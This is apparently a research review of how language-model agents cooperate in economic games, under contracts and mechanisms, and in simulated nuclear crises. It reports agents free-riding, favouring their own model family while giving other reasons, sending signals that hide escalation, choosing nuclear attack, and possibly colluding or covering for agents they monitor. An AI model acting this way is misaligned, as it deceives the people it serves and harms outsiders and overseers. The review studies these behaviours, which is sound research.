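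The swing from 2.5% to 91% suggests that these models have no fixed willingness to sacrifice themselves. They may also have been following instructions, as models learn to do, since each note specified what the model should want. Either way, whoever writes the prompt largely decides the outcome. These were single votes with no consequences, and an agent in a running game might choose differently.

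Extra resources made sacrifice less necessary. Of 40 groups that faced the worst scenario with 100 units in a shared treasury at the start, 10 kept all five members to the end.

### Keeping to a norm when breaking it pays

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested whether a moral context changes how models play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The simulation, called MoralSim, had a neutral version of each game and three business stories:

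- Two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings, and each can underreport.
- Two rival AI companies can violate users' privacy to gain an advantage, or hold back money from a shared fund for privacy protection.
- Two makers of a household cleaner can choose a cheap, harmful formula, or hold back money from a shared facility that makes an ingredient safe.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the privacy story, a company wins 75% of the new users if it alone violates privacy. If both do, watchdogs notice, the number of new users falls to 60, and the companies split them equally.

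Nine models played against opponents that always cooperated or always defected, so a model got nothing in return for cooperating, although it could not know this at the start. The table shows six of the nine models. The payoff is 100% for a model that always made its most profitable choice and 0% for one that always made its least profitable choice.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral contexts | Payoff, moral contexts |
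|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 92% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts, but none did so consistently. Most models followed the norm most often in the contract story and least often in the privacy story. This order is surprising because cheating on the contract harms only the other player, while the other two violations harm users or the environment. The paper suggests that the models treated a business partner better than a competitor. The partners had also made each other an explicit promise, which may have mattered as much.

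In half of the set-ups, the simulation ended early if a model's payoff fell below a threshold. Every model cooperated less under this threat. The models differed more in how they responded to their partner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most, and largely stopped cooperating with a partner that always defected. In the cleaner story, DeepSeek-R1 adjusted to its partner in the public goods game but defected against every partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

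### Whether reasoning models free-ride

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two least cooperative models in MoralSim, are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that such models are more likely to free-ride.

Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens, chooses one of two groups, and decides how many tokens to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the members. If all seven are in one group, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token. Members of one of the groups also receive 20 tokens for sanctions. Each token spent on sanctions either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3. In that group, full cooperation leaves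 each agent with 52 tokens at the end of a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

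The reasoning models contributed less than all four ordinary models tested, and o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was often that this maximised its own payoff. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference could be due to other features of that company's training. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, which suggests that reasoning may increase contributions.

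Tests of newer models do not support a general rule. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of this variation than its reasoning ability, size or generation. In the most direct comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Over successive generations, Google's models became much more cooperative and OpenAI's small models much less cooperative, although OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 still cooperated 48.4% of the time.

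Reasoning may instead make a model more responsive to its situation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also always cooperated in a game where cooperation was in their own interest. In Rehm's worst scenario, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups avoided starvation by reducing their membership, so reasoning helped them survive by making them readier to expel someone.

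A high cooperation rate can also be a weakness. The opponents in Affonso's study included strategies that always defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept cooperating after being betrayed. The last of the ten rounds is more informative, because the partner can no longer reward or punish the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as an agent would if it cooperated only to influence later rounds. Affonso suggests that cooperation may have value in itself for the Claude models, but cannot rule out that they do not apply this strategic reasoning.

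### Comforting other agents and giving things up for them

Agents at work rarely see a table of payoffs. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven more realistic settings, most of which gave the models working files and software tools. They define *welfare regard* as a tendency to care, for another's own sake, whether one's actions help or hurt it. They measured behaviour that resembles welfare regard, such as comforting another agent, sharing resources with it or protecting it in an experiment.

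Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour most often, in 38% of cases on average across the settings. The other four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3) ranged from 27% to 32%. But these averages combine acts that required a model to write a sentence with acts that required it to give up progress on its own task.

In one setting, a model managed another agent that received hostile comments on its code. Claude comforted the agent more often than any other model did, and Grok almost never did. Reporting the reviewer who wrote the comments would have taken more effort, and no model did so in more than 10% of its trials. In another setting, a model's jobs filled a queue for shared computing time, and a newcomer could make no progress unless the model gave up some of its places. Grok gave up places most often, followed by GPT, while Claude, Kimi and Gemini did so less often. Across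 all the settings where comfort and material help could be compared, Claude gave comfort more readily and GPT gave material help more readily, so a model's kind words poorly predict what it will give up.

In a further test, Claude monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one abused another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. The number left unreviewed affected its choice in three of the six conversations tested. In those three, Claude always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. In another test, Claude could help a struggling agent only by abandoning its own task. It kept working when the agent expressed mild or moderate distress and nearly always helped when the distress was severe.

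Claude and Gemini also favoured their own model families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Cassel and colleagues separated the effect of the name from that of the underlying model by changing the labels when agents needed shared resources. Claude shared in 51% of cases with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 15% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said that it shared for efficiency or refused so it could focus on its task, without mentioning the name. If agents like these allocated credit or computing time, customers could be worse off because of the model their own agent ran on.

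Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured *apparent* regard. A model that shares may be generalising its training to be helpful, assuming that the other agent has the same goal, or following human manners. Claude responds to how much the other agent needs and how much it would itself give up, as one would expect if its concern were real, but it also responds to labels, which suggests that any such concern is shallow. Regard between agents could also lead to harmful cooperation, such as a monitor covering up for the agent it is supposed to check.

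### The same payoffs in different words

If a model's choices reflected a stable weight on others' outcomes, rewording a game without changing its payoffs should make little difference to them. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) use the term *strategic robustness* for how stable choices are under such rewording. They reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, estimating the results from its published charts. GPT-4 never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma described as a meeting between chief executives, but it cooperated 98.7% of the time when the same game was described as friends seeking a compromise. Llama 2's cooperation rate rose from 3% to 91% between the same two descriptions.

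This is not necessarily a fault, because people also cooperate more when a game sounds communal, and a player may infer from the story what the other expects. These reasons apply less when only the format changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same strategic persona in different formats, using this report's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma.

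| Model | Largest change in cooperation from the format of the persona | Largest change from the framing of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 points | 3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 points | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 points | 9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 points | 9 points |

When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain persona and 23.0% with a descriptive one. Against opponents with fixed strategies, switching personas changed its cooperation rate by only 27 percentage points on average. The difference is probably larger between copies because each reacts to the other, so a slightly greater readiness to defect can end in mutual defection.

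Rewording a prompt does not always have such effects. In a small check with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* found that paraphrasing its prompts changed cooperation by less than 2 points on average. A result from a single prompt may therefore be reliable or badly misleading, and researchers can only tell which by testing more prompts.

### Cooperation as a habit

A model can also be too stable, cooperating the same way whether or not it helps anyone. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game modelled on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they choose to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund falls short of its target of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability p.

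Meeting the target costs each player 20 units on average and leaves 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore better for the group only if p is above 1/2. At p = 0.1, a group that pays nothing keeps 36 units per player on average, 16 more than a group that meets the target.

Four of the five models tested paid about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which course earned more at each risk level, but their payments hardly changed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, and it did so only when the prompt said that its own payoff was all that mattered.

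All of these groups would have looked highly cooperative in a standard high-risk test. The base prompt may have encouraged this behavior, since it included an instruction that the group "must" reach the target and hints at an equal split. But removing the hints and moral wording did not change the pattern.

### Generous examples in a group

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* whether cooperation in a group reflects its members' values. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which contributions tripled before the group shared them equally. Zero, one or two of the ten were *anchoring agents*, simple programs that always contributed everything. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

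Without anchoring agents, contributions started at around 55% of an agent's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchoring agent roughly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. But with anchoring agents present, the other agents gave less relative to what they predicted others would give. GPT-4.1 was an exception when contributions were public and there were two anchoring agents, giving more than it expected others to give. Hu and colleagues liken this to a chameleon adapting to scrutiny.

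The agents then played one more round with nine strangers and no anchoring agents. Their earlier experience of generous partners had no significant overall effect on how much they gave. Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchoring agents had produced compliance rather than lasting values.

The results show that a group's cooperation rate can rise without its members becoming more generous, but the test with strangers is weaker evidence. Playing a game does not change a language model's parameters, so a norm could carry over only through text, and the agents kept only a short summary of their beliefs. A person who cooperates with cooperators might also give less to strangers without having lost any values.

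### Textbook games and richer tests

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat what it has read. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that running more such games will reveal little about how advanced agents will behave in the world. It adds that models may notice they are being tested, and that current agents are not very strategic. An agent that cooperates because it does not see how to gain from defecting may give false reassurance.

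Hiding the names of the moves only partly deals with the problem. Affonso labelled the options with random letters but kept the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, which a model could easily recognise. The results extended to some other games. GPT-5 Nano also showed the least trust in games about lending money to a partner, and the Claude models showed the most. But the more cooperative models did not demand less when they bargained, so a cooperation rate in one game is not a reliable measure of general concern for others.

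Concordia, a text-based simulator, offers less familiar situations. A program acting as game master describes events, and the agents answer in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. In one setting, workers decided whether to join a strike that would raise everyone's wages if enough of them took part. In another, two villages negotiated a defence against raiders. The organisers scored the agents in scenarios the teams had not seen, with unfamiliar partners.

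The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that cooperation tuned to known situations carries over poorly to new ones.

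In richer tests, a low score can mean either that an agent was unwilling to cooperate or that it did not know how. Every agent in the contest ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that sometimes lost track of its task, so the scores are weak evidence of how willing stronger models are to cooperate. One setting also still contained three textbook games, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Cassel and colleagues used settings that are less like textbook games. The models mentioned suspecting a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts, though they may have suspected one without saying so.

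The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring separate properties instead, such as whether an agent will give up some of its own material payoff to help others, keeps its commitments or is easy to exploit. Researchers could test each property in many different tasks, then use simulations to check whether the properties predict how a group of agents behaves. These measures would have separated properties that a cooperation rate combines. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's readiness to cooperate after a betrayal might count as both altruism and exploitability.

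## Whether contracts can replace agents that care

An agent's concern for others would matter much less if the rules of an interaction made cooperation the best choice even for a selfish agent. A *mechanism* is an outside arrangement, such as a contract, a fine or a mediator, that changes which actions are in an agent's interest. Economists have long designed mechanisms for selfish people, and the same approach could work for AI agents.

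*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to prefer mechanisms such as contracts to making agents prosocial. Prosocial prompts and moral fine-tuning help only if users or developers choose to apply them. And agents that learn to maximise their own results in one-off dilemmas tend to learn to defect, so competition may undo their cooperative habits. A mechanism that works on selfish agents does not depend on the goodwill of users, developers or the agents themselves, though it may depend on that of whoever enforces it.

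### Four mechanisms for selfish models

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms. Each leaves agents free to act as they would have without it, and none adds payoffs from outside.

- *Repetition:* the same agents keep meeting and remember the last three rounds.
- *Reputation:* partners change every round, but each agent sees its partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
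- *Mediation:* an agent can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's plan is public, and it can, for example, cooperate for everyone if all agents delegate and defect for those who did if some don't.
- *Contract:* the agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winning design.

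The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another. The second agent decides whether to share the returns without knowing the first agent's choice. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

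With no mechanism, the models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time but contributed to the public good in only about 20% of cases. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

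| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition made cooperation almost universal when agents had a mechanism to support it, but rarer when they didn't. This is the best evidence for the rules-first view, because a prosocial agent that earns less than its rivals may not stay in use for long.

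The large differences between mechanisms are harder to explain. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium under all four, so the outcome depends on what the agents propose and expect. Under reputation, for example, models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Contracts had an advantage because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the others did.

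A contract can also raise the total payoff without protecting everyone who signs it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got had everyone defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely, but Tewolde and colleagues note that it could be "overly nice" when contracts were available.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so they had to barter, and an agent could accept a trade and then deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added hostile agents under eight sets of rules, and mediation held up best. They then rewrote the hostile agents' prompts several times to make the agents more damaging. The best attack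 cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market never collapsed. However, the simulation recorded every delivery, and the goods differed only in type and quantity, whereas a real trader can also deliver something that looks right but isn't.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

Contracts and mediators need someone to enforce them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selfish agents would cooperate simply because they knew they were alike.

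Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma of the first section is about to cooperate but considers switching to defection. If it thinks a similar partner would switch too with probability b, it does better to keep cooperating when b is above 1/2. The calculation is the same as for *homo moralis*, but here b is the agent's prediction about its partner rather than a moral weight. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

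Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six of them always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and hardly ever about the group's welfare, so the score probably did not work by making them care.

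The source of the score also had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when scores were high, even if the prompt attributed them to dice rolls or coin tosses. A partner could exploit such models with a meaningless certificate.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers to moral questions, pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the scores came from difficult exam questions, on which the models often gave different answers, pairs achieved about 2%. Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% result just above mediation, but they are comparing a prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, *CoopEval*'s models achieved 77% with repetition, 83% with mediation and 84% with contracts. The two studies used different models, so this comparison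 is also rough, but in it similarity did worse than all three.

### Effort that a contract cannot cover

A contract can depend only on facts that someone can verify. Huang and colleagues call a group of situations *incontractible* if a contract has to treat them alike even though no single course of action is best in all of them. For example, a lake with 100 tons of fish can supply 33 tons a month if the remaining fish multiply by 1.5, and 60 tons if they multiply by 2.5. A contract that cannot depend on the growth rate has to set the same limit in both cases, so the limit will be wrong in at least one of them.

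Hidden behaviour causes a similar problem. Suppose two companies' agents work on a joint software project. Anyone can check whether an agent took part, but not how hard it worked. Huang and colleagues have a formula that adds two levels of effort to an ordinary game. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, with all payoffs multiplied by six to avoid fractions, it gives these payoffs when both agents take part:

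| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| **A slacks** | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

The pair does best if both agents work hard, but either can then get 18 instead of 16 by slacking. A contract can fine an agent for dropping out of the project but not for slacking, because whoever enforces it cannot distinguish the four combinations of working hard and slacking. Any payment it sets must therefore be the same in all four, so either agent still gains 2 by slacking when the other works hard.

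A prosocial agent considers its partner's loss. Slacking gains the agent 2 points and lowers the pair's total by 1, so an agent that adds λ times the total to its own payoff works hard if λ is above 2.

### The cooperation gap

Huang and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. For a mechanism M, they define the *cooperation gap* as

Δ(M) = E[W* − W(M)]

where W* is the highest total that any actions could produce in a given situation, W(M) is the total in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under M, and E is the average over all situations. The theorem says that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available mechanism if each of them fails in at least some situations that can occur. A mechanism fails in a situation if no outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium for selfish agents.

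The proof is that even the best equilibrium has a lower total than W* in the situations where the mechanism fails, and can at most match W* in the others, so the average must be lower. The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the main question is how often it holds. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a social dilemma where an agent always gains by defecting, the condition holds if an agent can defect without leaving any evidence or if the gain from defecting is larger than any penalty the mechanism can impose.

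The theorem does not apply if the contract can cover everything relevant. If someone could verify effort in the software project, a fine of more than 2 points for slacking would be enough. The theorem also does not apply if payments can be as large as necessary and can depend on the right outcome.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more general objection in 1999. They argued that if the parties can predict their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, a contract can be written in terms of payoffs and need not describe every situation. In the software project, an agent that worked hard and got 13 can tell from its payoff that its partner slacked. Other economists doubt that real parties can predict their payoffs and commit in this way. But agents that meet repeatedly may not need a court, since an agent that gets 13 can stop working hard. Huang and colleagues tested hidden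 effort only in single encounters, where an agent has no later chance to respond.

The theorem also does not establish how large the gap is. In the example, selfish agents with no contract both defect, for a total of 8. If a contract forces them to take part, they can reach an equilibrium in which one works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 31. The highest possible total is 32, so the contract can recover 23 of the 24 points lost without it.

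### How models behaved under contracts

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B in such games, with each model playing a copy of itself. They prompted the selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and the prosocial agents to maximise the group's total, and gave a third group neither instruction. Some pairs could negotiate a contract that nobody enforced. Other pairs could negotiate a contract that another model turned into a program, which could change an agent's move, fine the agent or transfer points. The table gives the average efficiency, the percentage of games in which a pair reached the highest possible total, for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

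| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

When effort was not hidden, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16, and the remaining gap was not significant. This fits the theory. Selfish agents took part in the project 82% of the time under enforced contracts but often slacked.

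The measure makes the loss look larger than it was, because a pair that narrowly misses the highest total counts the same as one that defects. Selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63% of the points that prosocial agents earned without any contract. That is still far below the 97% that the best selfish equilibrium in the example would give, so much of the shortfall probably came from weak contracts and from pairs in which both agents slacked, rather than from the limit in the theorem.

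The middle column matters most to a designer who would otherwise leave a model as it is. With a contract, models without an instruction did nearly as well as prosocial ones, even though the contract could not mention effort. Enforcing the contract made no difference to how well the uninstructed models did. One reason may be that the prompt for unenforced contracts included the sentence "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms."

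Contracts helped less in the fishery. Huang and colleagues extended the shared lake described in the previous section so that five agents could vote on rules each month. Groups of prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more in total than groups of selfish agents, and their fish stocks lasted about four months longer. The maximum possible catch was 600 tons when stocks doubled every month. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons to the catch. Enforced contracts reduced it by about 28 tons when growth was predictable and had no clear effect when growth was random.

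The enforced contracts failed because the agents wrote bad rules. They set limits far below what the lake could supply and changed them in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the rules were clearly wasteful. One group of GPT-4o agents, for example, limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When growth was predictable, a limit of 10 tons each would have been ideal, so these failures are weak evidence of what contracts can achieve in principle, but they do show that how well a mechanism works depends on the agents that write its rules.

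Selfish agents also kept trying to over-harvest, in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7% under unenforced ones. In a small separate test with Grok, Huang and colleagues kept the contract the same and changed only whether they told Grok in the prompt that it would be enforced. When Grok was told to expect enforcement, violations fell from 27.3% to 4.0% in the simple games without hidden effort and from 84.7% to 51.3% in the fishery.

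### How much models care by default

Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its choices in the simple games, with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. They chose the λ that best fit those choices, allowing for some inconsistency. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma and Grok, and none of the four differed significantly from 0. Only GPT-4o had a high estimate, 4.10, but its choices were so inconsistent that the estimate had no clear upper limit.

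These numbers apply to one setting and are probably not a fixed trait of each model. Huang and colleagues added a table of payoffs to the prompts to steer the models towards rational play. The same models, again without an instruction, usually worked hard once they had a contract, even though an agent with a λ near 0 should slack whenever it expects its partner to work hard. The agreement seems to have changed how they treated each other, which a single λ cannot capture.

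### What the prosocial prompt tested

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents must be intrinsically prosocial, but their experiments tested a narrower claim. In the fishery, prosocial agents were told that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, "you get 50 as reward", while selfish agents were told they would get only 10. A group of prosocial agents therefore shares one objective and no longer faces a social dilemma. The difference between the groups partly shows that models pursue the objective they are given.

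The prompt also corresponds to an extremely large λ, since it tells the agent to ignore its own share. The experiments do not show whether a moderate weight would work, or whether a weight added through training would last when a user gives the agent a competing goal. In all these games, the outcome with the highest total was also the fairest, so the agents never had to choose between a higher total and a fairer outcome.

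The theorem does not guarantee that one prosocial agent will do well among selfish ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can make the fishery collapse, and that it gains most when nobody else is exploiting the lake. So prosocial agents have the same weakness as the unconditional cooperators described earlier.

### Checking another agent's values

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose verification, in which software agents inspect each other's code before working together and refuse to deal with any that lack a prosocial objective. An objective written in a prompt would be easy to find, but its presence does not show that the model will follow it. A prosocial disposition that comes from training has no such line to inspect.

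Testing an agent's behaviour instead is difficult because selfish agents often cooperate too. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain why a sacrifice is weak evidence of concern for others. An agent that gives up credits for another may value the other's success, but it may also expect a favour in return, or want the other to have more resources because they share a goal.

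Perrault and Wilder suggest experiments in which these motives lead to different behaviour. One varies whether the other agent will learn who helped it. If this changes how much an agent helps, the agent was at least partly hoping for something in return. Another gives an agent and its copy conflicting rewards. An agent that helped the copy out of real concern should keep helping, while one that helped because they shared a goal should stop. Each test depends on assumptions about how the model understands the situation, so they recommend combining several. They also found that changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave, so a certificate based on such tests might not hold once someone changes the prompt.

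Reliable verification would also help selfish agents. If two agents can read each other's programs, each can commit to working hard only if the other's program will do so too, so neither has to care about the other. Inspection would therefore protect prosocial agents from exploitation but also reduce the need for them, at least when both agents agree to be inspected.

### When rules and values substitute for each other

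Contracts and values can each supply part of the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a contract for the original prisoner's dilemma makes a lone defector pay its victim 1 point. Defecting against a cooperator then pays 4 instead of 5 and leaves the total unchanged, so the prosocial weight λ needed for cooperation falls from 2 to 1. If the payment is 2 points, even a selfish agent gains nothing by defecting. A designer who can enforce only small penalties can therefore make up the difference by giving the agents a moderate prosocial weight. Values add little if someone can verify every relevant action and impose large enough penalties, and the same is true of contracts if all the agents are reliably prosocial, as in the experiments with hidden effort.

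Rules are not enough without values when an agent can cheat without leaving evidence, because no one can then penalize the cheating. Much of the work people might give to AI agents allows this. For example, a client can more easily check whether a report arrived on time than whether the agent looked hard for errors. Repeated dealings help if the client eventually notices the results, but some harm appears too late or affects someone else.

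Prosocial agents need rules when some of the other agents may be selfish. A mediator or an enforceable contract limits what a defector can take, so prosocial agents can cooperate without having to trust everyone they meet. But they can still end up with poor rules. In one set of five fishery runs, prosocial GPT-4o agents with enforced contracts preserved the lake every time, but in three of those runs each agent caught only about one ton a month.

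Outsiders may need protection both from contracts and from agents that care about each other. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can become collusion. Two sellers' agents could sign an enforceable contract to keep prices high, and strong concern for each other would make them more likely to keep it. Their customers would benefit only if the rules banned such contracts or the agents also counted customers' losses.

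## Restraint and escalation in simulated crises

In most of the games so far, an agent could at worst leave another with fewer points, whereas in a military crisis the main stake is harm to others. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 run eight simulated nations for 14 days, with 27 actions to choose from. All five models escalated early on, with no predictable pattern, and in rare cases some chose a nuclear attack.

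### A nuclear crisis between two models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then issues a *signal*, which declares what it intends to do, and chooses an *action*, which may differ from the signal. Both sides act at the same time. The actions come from a 30-step ladder that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models see a description of each step but not its value.

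| Value | Number of steps | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Surrender, withdrawals, symbolic concessions |
| 0 | 1 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
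| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that picks the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ends the game. At nuclear levels, an action also has a 5–15% chance of accidentally going up by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knows this was an accident.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached step 450 or higher. Payne counts this as nuclear use, but the range includes the threats at 850 and 950, so the actual rate of nuclear use may be somewhat lower. The next table shows how often each model reached the higher steps.

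| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, which was 1000 on the escalation scale. Two of its games reached that level because accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy seemed about to strike first.

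The models de-escalated only by fighting less fiercely, and none chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took, a return to the original positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

### Signals and actions

Payne counted a signal as honest if it was within 50 points of the action. GPT-5.2's signals were honest 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at levels between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later.

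The design limits what these gaps can show. A model sees its opponent's signal only after both have acted, so a false signal cannot mislead it about the current move and can only affect the sender's reputation. One of Payne's main examples is also weaker than the paper's account suggests. After acting with restraint for most of a game, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose 725 on its last move, and an accident raised the action to 1000. Payne describes this as a surprise attack that exploited the model's reputation.

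### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest step it reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
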